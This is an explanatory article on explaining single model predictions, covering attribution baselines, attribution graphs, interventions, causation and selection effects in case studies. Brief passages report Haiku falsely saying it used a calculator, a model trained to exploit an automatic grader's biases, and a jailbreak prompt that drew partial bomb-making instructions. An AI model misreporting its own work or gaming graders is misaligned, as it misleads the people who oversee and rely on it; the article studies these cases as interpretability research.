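# Case studies of individual model predictions: how examples are chosen and what one explained example can establish

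## Ways of explaining a single prediction

A machine-learning model is a function that turns an input into an output, such as a photograph into a label, a loan application into a score, or the start of a sentence into its next word. By convention, f stands for the model, x for the input and f(x) for the prediction. Engineers design the training procedure, but training sets the model's internal numbers, and a large neural network has billions of them. A person who reads them will not learn why a particular x produced its f(x). Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to give the reason in terms a person can follow.

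A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as "the model turned this applicant down mainly because of her debts". A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over a stated range of inputs, such as "every extra thousand of debt lowers an applicant's score by two points". In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed papers from twelve large computer-science conferences and found that most of the field's effort has gone into explaining single predictions. A case study is a detailed explanation of one or a few predictions, presented as evidence about a model or a method.

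### Four kinds of explanation

Much of this work is attribution, which means assigning parts of one output to inputs, internal components or training examples, usually with a score for each. The most popular form scores input features, such as the pixels of an image, the words of a text or the boxes on a form. For images, the scores usually appear as a heatmap over the picture. One simple method colours each pixel according to the gradient, which measures how much the model's output f(x) would change if that pixel changed very slightly. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes networks that judged whether a person in a photograph was smiling. Heatmaps helped Stefanowski's group trace a bias that made the networks consistently label people wearing neckties as not smiling.

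A counterfactual explanation describes how an input would have to differ for the model to decide otherwise, such as "With 7,000 less debt you would have got the loan." These methods search for the smallest change that flips the decision, and they are usually designed to avoid changing anything the person cannot alter, such as age. Several counterfactuals can be true of the same decision.

An attribution graph is a diagram showing which features inside a model contributed to one output and how those features influenced each other. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that a person can often name. For example, if a language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", the graph might have arrows from the words "capital" and "France" to a feature for French cities, and from that feature to "Paris".

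*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes how to build such a graph. Researchers first train a more readable stand-in for some of the network's layers, which expresses each layer's work as a sum of a few features. They run the prompt through it and hold other parts of the network, such as its attention patterns (which govern how information moves between words), at the values they took on that prompt. The remaining influences then add up. The strength of an arrow is the source feature's activity multiplied by how much its output, carried through the frozen parts, pushes the target feature up or down. Because the stand-in is an approximation, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a 2026 paper that uses the technique, adds a correction for its errors. The corrected stand-in behaves exactly like the original model,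 but only on that one input. A different prompt needs different corrections and gives a different graph.

The raw graph can have thousands of nodes, so somebody has to cut it down. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), human experts derive the final circuit, the subset of components and connections said to carry out the behaviour. The diagram that readers see therefore depends partly on human judgement.

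Other methods explain a prediction by ranking training examples by their influence on it. An example's influence is roughly an estimate of how the prediction would have changed if that example had been left out of training. If a spam filter blocks a message about a prize draw, the highest-ranked examples might be a few old prize-draw messages that users had marked as spam.

Some of the four kinds are used much more than others. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Of these, 24 had used feature attribution, nine had used counterfactuals, four had used methods that study a model's internal mechanisms (which include attribution graphs), and three had traced outputs to training data.

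### A loan score worked by hand

Feature scores look like plain facts about a prediction, but each one depends on a comparison. A model simple enough to compute on paper makes this visible. Let a bank score applicants by

f(x) = 20 + 1 × income − 2 × debt + 3 × years in current job,

with income and debt in thousands, and let it lend to anyone who scores 50 or more. An applicant earns 40, owes 15 and has been in her job for two years. Her score is 20 + 40 − 30 + 6 = 36, and the bank turns her down.

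The contribution of the applicant's debt to her prediction can be measured only against a comparison point. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call this point the baseline and write it x′. Most additive attribution methods require the contributions of all the features to add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the applicant's prediction and the baseline's. For a linear score, each feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline's value.

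The baseline here is the bank's average applicant, who earns 50, owes 9 and has five years in the job, for a score of 67. Income contributes 1 × (40 − 50) = −10, debt −2 × (15 − 9) = −12, and years in the job 3 × (2 − 5) = −9. These add up to −31, the difference between the applicant's score of 36 and the average applicant's 67. With this baseline, debt lowered the score most, followed closely by income.

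We can also compare her with a typical first-time borrower, who earns 30, owes 15 and started work a year ago, or with an imaginary applicant who has zero in every field.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Income | Debt | Years in job | Sum | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 67 | −10 | −12 | −9 | −31 | 36 |
| First-time borrower | 23 | +10 | 0 | +3 | +13 | 36 |
| All zeros | 20 | +40 | −30 | +6 | +16 | 36 |

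Her income hurt her in the top row and helped her in the other two. Her debt went from the biggest factor to no factor. The model and the applicant are the same in every row, and the arithmetic is correct in each. A bank that wanted to defend its decision could choose the row that best supported it. No row is obviously the right one. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that data in tables rarely have a neutral reference point, so the choice of zero, mean or median can fundamentally shift the result.

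A counterfactual explanation for the same applicant doesn't require a baseline. Her score is 14 points short of the threshold, and she could reach it with either 7,000 less debt or 14,000 more income. Choosing which of these to report is arbitrary, as the choice of baseline was.

Features can interact in more complicated models, which creates a further difficulty. Sarpong and Commey use the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), where the prediction is 1. They apply Integrated Gradients, which averages each feature's gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies that average by the distance the feature moves. (On a linear score the gradient is constant, so the method reduces to the sums above.) With a baseline of (0, 0), both features rise together, each has an average gradient of ½, and each gets half the credit. With a baseline of (1, 0), only x₂ moves,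 so it gets all the credit.

### Plausible and faithful

An explanation is plausible if it looks reasonable to a person, and faithful if it correctly describes what the model computed. In the loan example, anyone can check faithfulness against the formula. There is usually no such formula available for a neural network, so people may be tempted to judge an explanation by its plausibility instead.

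Stefanowski reports a survey of how people judge explanations by eye. The 148 respondents saw photographs of well-known animals with different regions highlighted, and picked the explanations they thought best without knowing which method had produced them. They also said which body parts should matter for recognising each animal. For some animals, their choices correlated strongly with these expectations. Respondents who expected stripes to matter for a zebra or tiger tended to prefer one method, and those who expected the trunk to matter for an elephant tended to prefer another. These correlations are useful for understanding people's preferences, but they are not evidence that the network used the stripes.

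An odd-looking explanation may reflect a fault in the model or in the explanation method. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph "bird", but the heatmap highlights the branch and not the bird. The model may really rely on branches, perhaps because nearly all the training photographs of birds had branches in them, in which case the heatmap is faithful and the model is faulty. Or the model may rely on beak and feathers, as it should, and the heatmap method has failed. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) uses a bird classifier to make this point, and adds that a plausible heatmap is ambiguous too. A heatmap that highlights the bird may come from a sound model and a faithful explanation, or from a faulty model and an unfaithful explanation whose errors happen to hide the fault.

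Looking at a heatmap cannot show whether it is faithful to the model's computation, because the computation is not in the picture. The viewer compares the heatmap with an idea of how birds should be recognised. The necktie case is more convincing than a heatmap alone because the networks also made the errors one would expect if neckties mattered. When the researchers then applied techniques for removing the unwanted concept, most of the techniques improved measures of fairness between groups as well as the look of the heatmaps.

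### Interventions

An intervention means changing an input, an internal activation or the training data and observing the effect on the output. Lowering the debt on the loan form from 15 to 8 and seeing the score rise from 36 to 50 is an intervention on the input. Retraining the spam filter without the old prize-draw messages would be an intervention on the training data.

Inside a network the standard tool is activation patching. Researchers pick some components, call them S, run the model on x, and replace the activity of S with a reference value while everything else proceeds normally. Barez and colleagues define the effect of S as

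M(f(x)) − M(f(x) with S replaced),

where M is a number read off the output, for instance how strongly the model favours the right answer over a wrong one. A large difference means that S was doing something that mattered to this prediction.

One way to explain a prediction is to trace the model components that produced it. For example, when a small language model reads the repeated sequence A B C A B, the natural next token is C. One component, a previous-token head, writes information about each token into the position after it, so the position of C contains information about B. Another, called an induction head, uses that information to find C and copy it. A plot of the model's attention would show the final B linked to C, but it could look the same if the rest of the network ignored the head's output. Disabling such heads tests whether the network uses their output. In small attention-only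 models, such experiments have shown that induction heads do contribute to the model's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt.

An intervention is stronger evidence than a heatmap or diagram alone because it can show that an explanation is wrong. The claim "S produced this output" implies that changing S should change the output, and the experiment can show that it doesn't.

Interventions also have weaknesses. The reference value in activation patching can be zero, an average, or the activity from a deliberately altered input, and this choice can change the measured effect, so the baseline problem arises here too. Removing a component may have no effect because another does the same job. Editing the form shows how the model treats a different form, not what would happen if the applicant paid off her debts, since her savings might shrink at the same time. Similarly, Sarpong and Commey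 caution against treating attribution scores as causal effects, because that interpretation holds only under assumptions about where the data came from, and authors rarely state them.

### How often researchers test their explanations

Nauta and colleagues also counted how authors had evaluated their methods. Of 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method, one in three relied only on anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that look convincing. One in five included a study with users. It is hard to say what has happened since, because later counts measure other things.

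Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, mostly from 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness by experiment and 11% claimed a user study. The researchers did not report what share offered only anecdotes, and the remaining 44% is not an estimate of that share, since some of those papers are theoretical or evaluate something else. The model's answers agreed with the researchers' own in 88% of 25 spot checks, so the percentages are approximate.

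People who apply explanation methods to practical problems seem to test them less than people who invent them. Saarela and Podgorelec (2024), in *Recent Applications of Explainable AI (XAI)*, reviewed 512 journal articles that apply these methods. More than 58% did not evaluate their explanations, and about 20% relied on anecdotal evidence. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports that 0.7% of all the explainable-AI papers it found included evidence from human evaluation. It used keywords to identify the papers involving people, so it probably missed some. Because it counts all explainable-AI papers rather than only applied ones, its figure is not directly comparable with those from the 2024 review.

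Of the 34 practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, eight said they had not evaluated whether their explanations were correct. Five of those eight assumed they were correct because the explanations matched what they had expected to see.

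## What one explained example can and cannot prove

One convincing example can be enough to support a narrow claim, but it is little evidence for a broad one. Suppose a researcher has traced how a language model answered one question about Texas. She might conclude that a certain group of features helped produce that answer. She might also conclude that the model answers geography questions by reasoning in steps, a claim about thousands of questions she has not examined. The table ranks six conclusions that people draw from single cases, starting with the one that requires the least evidence.

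| Claim | What it needs beyond the traced case |
|---|---|
| This component mattered here | An intervention on the component in that same case |
| Such a mechanism exists | Checks that the explanation method did not itself create the appearance of a mechanism |
| The mechanism is common | A defined set of cases, a random sample from it, and a count that includes the failures |
| This is how the model does the task | The same count, plus evidence that no other mechanism does much of the work |
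| The explanation method is reliable | Trials on models whose workings the researchers already know, including some that lack the mechanism |
| A feared mechanism is absent | A method that rarely misses the mechanism, applied across the situations where it might operate |

### Existence, frequency and absence

One sound example can prove an existence claim, which says that a mechanism operates in at least one case, and it can refute a universal claim. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic describe an example that does both in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line, and suppressing or replacing those features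 changed the final word. They had expected Haiku to choose its rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. This one poem shows that Haiku can plan a rhyme in advance, which refutes the claim that it always improvises them.

One explained poem is very weak evidence for a prevalence claim, such as a claim about the share of poems that Haiku plans. Suppose a researcher draws one poem at random and finds planning in it. If Haiku planned only 5% of its poems, she would still have had a one-in-twenty chance of drawing a planned one, so at the usual 95% confidence she can say only that the share is at least 5%. If she picked the poem because the planning was easy to see, she can say only that the share is not zero. Lindsey and colleagues examined more poems and found features for planned words in about half of them. Their tool may have lacked the right features for the other half, so this figure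 is not an estimate of how often Haiku plans.

Showing that a mechanism is absent is even harder, and a single example in which it doesn't appear is almost no evidence. If a researcher checks 100 random cases with a perfect tool and finds nothing, the mechanism could still operate in about 3% of cases, because at that rate 100 cases would all miss it with a probability of roughly 0.05 (0.97¹⁰⁰). Real tools also miss mechanisms that are there. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If a tool reveals the mechanism in only a quarter of the cases where it operates, the same 100 empty results are compatible with a share of about 12%.

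In another example, Haiku had to work out the cosine of 23,423 and wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have. The attribution graph contained no sign of a real calculation, so the researchers think Haiku guessed, though they say they cannot rule out a computation that their method fails to detect. They also think that if their present methods found nothing wrong with a model, this should count only very modestly against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous.

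### How Haiku completed a sentence about Dallas

In the best-known and simplest case from the same work, Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". A person would first recall that Dallas is in Texas, then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Haiku might do the same, or it might have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in its training data. The output is the same either way, so the researchers had to look inside the model to find out which it did.

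A typical neuron in a language model responds to many unrelated things, which makes the neurons hard to read directly. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on method, call the readable stand-in that the team used a replacement model. It keeps the original's attention layers and substitutes new components for its MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons), which process information at each word. The new components are the features of a cross-layer transcoder, 30 million of them in Haiku's case. Each feature reads the network's activity at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Training minimises

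Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + sparsity penalty,

where the sum runs over the layers, y is the output of the real MLP layer and ŷ is the transcoder's reconstruction of it. The penalty keeps the number of active features low, at an average of 235 per token (a word or piece of a word) in the largest version for Haiku. The formula rewards matching the original's outputs layer by layer. Nothing in it requires the transcoder to arrive at them in the way Haiku does.

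The researchers added error terms to correct this stand-in on the Dallas prompt, then computed the attribution graph. Such graphs often have hundreds of nodes even after pruning. To simplify the graph, they looked at passages that activated each feature, labelled the feature, and grouped features with related meanings by hand. The groups included "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". A "say" group pushes the model towards a certain kind of output. In the resulting diagram, "Dallas" activates "Texas", "capital" activates "say a capital", and both "Texas" and "say a capital" feed "say Austin".

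The team then experimented on Haiku itself, inhibiting one group at a time by forcing its features to a negative multiple of their normal activity. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but barely changed "say a capital", and Haiku named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" led Haiku to continue with something that was not a capital.

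They also ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and got a graph of the same shape, with California features where the Texas ones had been. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

The graph also had direct positive connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypass Texas. Lindsey and colleagues therefore conclude that Haiku performed genuine two-step reasoning on this prompt alongside a shortcut. Citing the case as proof that Haiku reasoned instead of remembering leaves out the shortcut.

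### From the diagram to Haiku

The conclusion that Haiku used a Texas step depends on three premises: the graph correctly describes the replacement model, the replacement model works the way Haiku does, and the interventions confirm the step.

The full graph describes the replacement model almost by definition, since the arrows into each feature add up to that feature's input. The published diagram is less exact, because pruning typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained, and grouping simplifies the graph further. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method good enough, and they accept that grouping by hand is somewhat subjective. The labels are also rough. For example, one of the "Texas" features responds to text about law and government in Texas, a detail that hardly matters for this prompt but could matter for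 another. But the researchers fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effect of any intervention, so they could not redraw the groups to suit the results.

The match between the replacement model and the original is much less certain. Ameisen and colleagues ran a replacement for a small 18-layer research model, not Haiku, without error terms, and it chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. To exclude trivial prompts, they used ones that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Adding the error terms makes the outputs match exactly, but a match obtained this way is no evidence about mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a curve at one point and drifts away elsewhere.

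A better test is to disturb both models in the same way and compare the resulting changes. In the small model, one layer after the disturbance, the two sets of changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), published after *Circuit Tracing*, reports a test on a toy network that computes a logical formula in known steps. The transcoder could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations and still match the network's behaviour. The same fault could produce a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" where Haiku has only the longer route through "Texas". It gives no reason to think that the transcoder invented the Texas step, because the fault hides real intermediate steps.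 The evidence for the direct connection may therefore be weaker than the evidence for the two-step path, although people who doubt that language models reason would probably find the direct connection easier to believe.

The interventions matter most because they test Haiku itself. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the researchers read "Sacramento" off the original model. If the replacement misrepresented Haiku, it would tend to predict effects that Haiku did not show. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the swap reduces the dependence on the replacement but does not remove it, because the features the researchers manipulate still belong to the transcoder.

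Lindsey and colleagues warn, however, that some interventions are less informative because their results agree with the graph by construction. When they change a feature, they hold the MLP outputs at preset values up to a chosen layer and let the network run freely only after it. Effects on features before that layer are guaranteed to agree with the graph's direct arrows. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a chain in which feature A excites B, B excites C, and C favours token X. Inhibiting A automatically lowers B, so the test is whether C and X change as well. In the Dallas case, the fall in "Texas" after inhibiting "Dallas" may therefore have been close to automatic. The change in Haiku's answer was not, and Lindsey and colleagues regard effects on the output as the most important validation.

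The experimenters also had some freedom in how they intervened. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several intervention layers and kept the one with the largest effect, and they describe their choice of strengths as somewhat ad hoc. When they add a feature that was not active on a prompt, they often set it well above its typical level. Strongly activating California features might produce "Sacramento" without going through the rest of the circuit, especially since the original graph connects "Texas" to the output "Austin" directly as well as through "say Austin". Applying the same intervention to a prompt about California that has nothing to do with capitals would help show whether the effect depends on the rest of the circuit. Either way, the swap is good evidence that information about the state affects the answer, but weaker evidence for the exact connections in the circuit.

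Some of the best support comes from a different model and method. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the same question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, using its own neurons and no transcoder. Their procedure picked out 257 neurons, from which they chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups matching the earlier categories, but the match is weaker evidence than it sounds because the people who chose the 23 knew the earlier result. The interventions are stronger evidence. Changing any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and suppressing "Texas" led it to name capitals of other states.

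Arora and colleagues then varied the activity of one neuron from the "say a capital" group, from zero to twice its normal level, across 50 questions about state capitals. For more than half of the questions, they could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The experiment provides evidence about a defined set of cases, which the Dallas prompt alone could not, but it concerns one neuron in Llama and not the whole circuit in Haiku.

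In August 2025 Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, reported both the Texas step and the shortcut in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. They also likened an attribution graph to an execution trace, the record of what a program did on one run. A graph can show how a model added 57 and 39, but it does not directly show how the model adds numbers in general. To claim to know how a model does a task, a researcher has to compare many graphs and find what they share.

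### Did the Texas step cause the answer?

Even the weakest claim in the table, that a component mattered in this example, raises the old philosophical problem of actual causation, which is the question of what caused a particular event rather than what generally causes events of that kind. The usual starting point is the but-for test, under which C caused E if E would not have happened without C. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the idea from David Hume in 1748 to the philosopher David Lewis, who formalized it in 1973, and shows that interpretability research mostly takes it for granted. Activation patching, for instance, applies the but-for test to part of a network.

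The but-for test fails under overdetermination, when several causes are each sufficient for the same output. In an example Mueller borrows from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment and shatter it. Either rock alone would have shattered the bottle, so by the but-for test neither rock broke it.

The Dallas circuit has two routes to "Austin", so it could have the same structure. Suppose each route contributes 1 to a score, and the model answers "Austin" whenever the total is at least 1. These invented numbers show how the choice of intervention affects the conclusion.

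| Intervention | Texas route | Direct route | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | Austin |
| Remove the Texas route | 0 | 1 | 1 | Austin |
| Remove the direct route | 1 | 0 | 1 | Austin |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 | Something else |
| Force the Texas route to −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | Something else |

Removing either route alone does not change the answer, so a careless experimenter would conclude that neither matters. Forcing the Texas route to a negative value changes the answer because it removes that route's contribution and also cancels the direct route's.

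Lindsey and colleagues set features to negative values in their inhibition tests. Ameisen and colleagues say that they often need negative values to change a prediction, and suspect that this is because their interventions capture only part of the mechanism. A second route to the same answer would also make negative values necessary. So the Dallas experiments show that the Texas features were active when Haiku answered "Austin" and could change that answer, but not that Haiku would have failed to give it without them.

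Setting features to strongly negative values can also make a minor contributor look decisive. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model trained to exploit known biases in an automatic grader, such as giving higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". In the attribution graph, the route through features for the grader's biases was quite weak, and routes through ordinary recipe features were stronger. Yet setting the bias features to negative values changed the answer to "vegetables". Someone who saw only the intervention might well have concluded that the grader's biases were the main reason for the original answer.

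Networks also have a version of this problem that philosophers call preemption, in which one cause takes effect only if another fails. If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's does nothing, but it would have broken the bottle had she missed. Mueller identifies preemption with the backup heads that researchers have found in language models, which are attention components that take over when someone disables the ones that normally do the job. Disabling the main component may then barely affect the output, and disabling the backup by itself has no effect. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophy paper, draws the general lesson that unchanged behaviour after an intervention may not show that the component had no role. It gives overdetermination as an example of why, and calls it ubiquitous in both biological and artificial networks.

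According to Mueller, redundancy is common, but as of 2024 nobody had demonstrated fully simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of several causes of the same output usually add up, so removing one cause measurably reduces the total. In the table, an experimenter who recorded the total as well as the answer would have seen the total fall from 2 to 1. Measuring the model's preference for "Austin" is therefore safer than checking whether the word changes, but it does not help when one cause already brings that preference so near its maximum that a second adds almost nothing.

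One remedy is to remove components in combination, but the number of tests grows quickly, since 20 groups of features have more than a million possible combinations. Mueller also recommends switching components on where they are normally inactive, because a cause that is sufficient by itself should then produce the behaviour. The Sacramento swap is partly a test of this kind, so it is more informative than inhibition alone.

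If the arrows in an attribution graph show that "Dallas" drives "Texas" and "Texas" drives "Austin", it does not strictly follow that "Austin" depends on "Dallas". Lewis knew that an event can have causes that fail the but-for test, and proposed that C causes E if a chain of but-for dependences connects them. Hall's counterexample is a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks, and survives. He ducked because of the boulder and survived because he ducked, but it would be odd to say that the boulder saved his life. To find out whether "Austin" depends on "Dallas", someone has to test the two ends of the chain, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they inhibited "Dallas" and got other capitals.

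### Existence proofs and the case for exploring

Lindsey and colleagues call their cases "existence proofs", meaning concrete evidence that specific mechanisms operate in certain contexts. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate more widely but say they cannot guarantee it. "Existence proof" seems the right description of the Dallas case. The Texas features mattered, and at least one production model has combined two facts internally on the way to an answer. The case does not show how often Haiku does so.

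Researchers sometimes followed a single example with a count. In the model trained to exploit the grader, they tested a feature for the grader's biases on 100 short questions and statements. It was active on all 100 when they formatted the text as a dialogue with an assistant, and on only one when they removed that formatting. This count shows how often the feature was active in a stated set of cases, with a comparison, and it took little more work than a single diagram.

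"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" argues that qualitative investigations are "ultimately the best judge of a method's value", just as the discoveries people make with a microscope determine its usefulness. It describes interpretability as a young field still looking for the right concepts, and notes that descriptive work came before many of the conceptual breakthroughs in biology.

Studying a single example can help researchers find a hypothesis. Simple tools can often test a hypothesis once somebody has it, but thinking of it may be the hard part. The team's first guess about rhyming was wrong, and a benchmark score would not have led them to look at the line break. Exploration can also be quick. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person can spot key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within an hour or two, though follow-up tests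 can take longer.

The argument supports a method's value but not its reliability. Suppose a tool's diagrams are wrong half the time. Researchers who test every diagram before believing it could still make many discoveries with the tool and would be right to value it, but a safety inspector who had to act on each diagram without testing it would be misled half the time. A list of discoveries leaves out the failures, so readers cannot use it to tell such a tool from one that is nearly always right. Lindsey and colleagues say that they did not formally preregister their hypotheses or run a blinded comparison, and that their belief that the method found things they would not have guessed is subjective.

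Reliability has to be measured across cases. Ameisen and colleagues did this on 20 prompts by removing each feature in the graph in turn and comparing the effects on later features with the influence the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement in order. By that measure, the graphs are a fairly good guide to what an intervention will do, but a researcher who wants to rely on any one arrow still has to test it.

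## How the choice of examples changes what they show

Suppose a researcher makes heatmaps for 50 photographs of birds and prints the one whose bright patch falls most neatly on the bird. Readers who take it as typical will think better of the method than all 50 heatmaps would justify. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when an example's chance of being shown depends on how it turned out. Printing the heatmap for the first photograph in the folder, whatever it looked like, would have avoided this distortion.

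A researcher can create a selection effect without being dishonest, by choosing an example because it shows the method at its clearest. Cherry-picking is the narrower practice of showing a favourable example or explanation in place of the one the stated selection rule would have given, as when a researcher says she is showing the first photograph but shows the eleventh. Outsiders often cannot detect it. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reports that cherry-picking can be statistically indistinguishable from ordinary variation, even under strong assumptions about transparency.

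A tidy example is suitable for explaining a method, or a finding that rests on other evidence, as long as nobody later counts the example as evidence. Publication bias is selection among whole studies. If ten teams try a method and only the team with clear results writes a paper, readers will get too favourable an impression even if that team reports every case it tried.

### Where selection enters

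Selection begins with the choice of prompts. In their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues used prompts simple enough for their replacement model to handle, and they had not scaled the method beyond about a hundred tokens. Their medical example described a patient with textbook symptoms and a clear candidate diagnosis. Real case notes are longer and messier, so we can infer little from the example about how Haiku handles them.

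A fixed rule for choosing prompts stops researchers from picking the examples they like best, but it can still exclude some kinds of cases. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, looked for planning in code written by Gemma-2-2B. From a standard set, they used the first 60 tasks that the model solved correctly, so the results don't cover what the model does when it gets a task wrong.

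More cases drop out because the tool fails on them. According to Lindsey and colleagues, their method gives little insight when the reasoning is spread over several sentences, when the prompt or the chain of internal steps is long, when the prompt mentions obscure things, or when the model just copies an earlier word. The mechanisms that remain are short and built from concepts the transcoder has learned. These successful cases would look much the same whether or not most of Haiku's computation works this way, so someone who reads only them has little basis for concluding that it does.

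It is also hard to use the method to explain why a model did not do something. Lindsey and colleagues traced Haiku's response to a trick prompt that got it to begin giving bomb-making instructions. The graph showed which features produced the words, but not why the refusal features stayed mostly inactive, which is probably the more important question for a safety researcher.

People then decide which results are interesting. On a typical prompt, many of the active features do something obvious, such as indicating that the text is about numbers. Lindsey and colleagues call these circuits "boring" and mostly leave them out. Expectations can also influence the choice. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that developers who judge explanations by eye are prone to confirmation bias. People are more likely to show a graph that surprises them or confirms what they hoped than one that nobody can make sense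 of.

Researchers also choose settings, such as which layer to intervene on and how strongly. Ameisen and colleagues usually kept the layer with the largest effect. This is a sensible way to find where a mechanism operates, but the largest of many noisy measurements tends to be higher than the true value. Suppose an intervention works 10% of the time at each of 40 layers, and a researcher runs it 20 times per layer. The best layer will appear to work at least 25% of the time in about five out of six such experiments. Choosing the layer on one set of prompts and measuring the effect on another avoids this exaggeration.

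Researchers label the features in a graph after building it, when they already know what the model answered. If a feature responds to both Texas and state law, someone who has just seen the answer "Austin" will be inclined to call it "Texas". Automated labels, which usually come from texts that activate the feature, can also mislead. Birardi and Paulo point out in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* that researchers often don't check these labels by intervention.

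Publication is the last filter on which examples readers see. Lindsey and colleagues report that in many other cases they could not reach a satisfactory description of the mechanism. A team that finds all of its graphs too tangled to interpret may have nothing to publish, so readers may never learn of its failures.

### How much a chosen example is worth

A simple model shows how quickly selection weakens evidence. Let p be the probability that a case yields a convincing example if the explanation method works, and q the probability if it doesn't. Take p = 0.5 and q = 0.05. If a researcher picks one case without looking at the result and it turns out to be convincing, the evidence favours "works" by

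p / q = 0.5 / 0.05 = 10 to 1.

This number is called a likelihood ratio. It says how much more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under the other.

Now suppose she tries N cases and shows the best one. Her readers learn only that at least one of the N was convincing. If the cases are independent, the probability that none is convincing is (1 − p)ᴺ when the method works and (1 − q)ᴺ when it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore

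[1 − (1 − p)ᴺ] / [1 − (1 − q)ᴺ].

| Cases tried | Chance of a convincing example if the method works | Chance if it does not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| 5 | 97% | 23% | 4.3 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40% | 2.5 |
| 20 | almost 100% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 50 | almost 100% | 92% | 1.08 |

Even a worthless method will probably produce a convincing example in 50 attempts, so the best of 50 is almost no evidence that a method works. A reader who initially thought the method was equally likely to work or be worthless should be 91% confident that it works after seeing one unselected success, 71% after seeing the best of ten, and 52% after seeing the best of 50.

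Reporting all the results fixes most of this problem. Each convincing case multiplies the odds of "works" by 10, and each unconvincing one multiplies them by 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. If five cases out of ten were convincing, the evidence favours "works" by about 4,000 to 1. If only one was, it favours "does not work" by about 32 to 1. A paper that printed only the best example would look the same in both situations.

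Readers seldom know N, the number of attempts, and the researcher may not know it either. If she glances at a graph, finds it dull and moves on, that counts as an attempt, but she probably didn't write it down.

Selecting the best example does less harm when a worthless method would almost never produce one as good. Suppose the chance of an example this good is 1 in 20 if the method works and 1 in 10,000 if it doesn't. One unselected example this good then favours "works" by 500 to 1, and one chosen as the best of 50 still favours it by about 185 to 1. This is a reason to value precise predictions. In the Dallas experiment, many accidents could have changed the model's answer from "Austin" to something else, but few would have produced "Sacramento", the capital of the state whose features the researchers had put in.

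### When an existence claim survives selection

An existence claim needs only one true case, so a long search doesn't weaken it. Suppose a naturalist visits 200 islands and on one of them finds a bird that everyone thought was extinct. The species still exists even though she didn't find it on the other 199, provided she identified the bird correctly.

Suppose a researcher tests many cases for a mechanism in a model. Let a be the test's false-positive rate, the chance that a case without the mechanism passes. If she tests N such cases, she should expect N × a false confirmations. With 200 such cases and a rate of 1%, that is two, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A single confirmed case from a search of that size could easily be a mistake.

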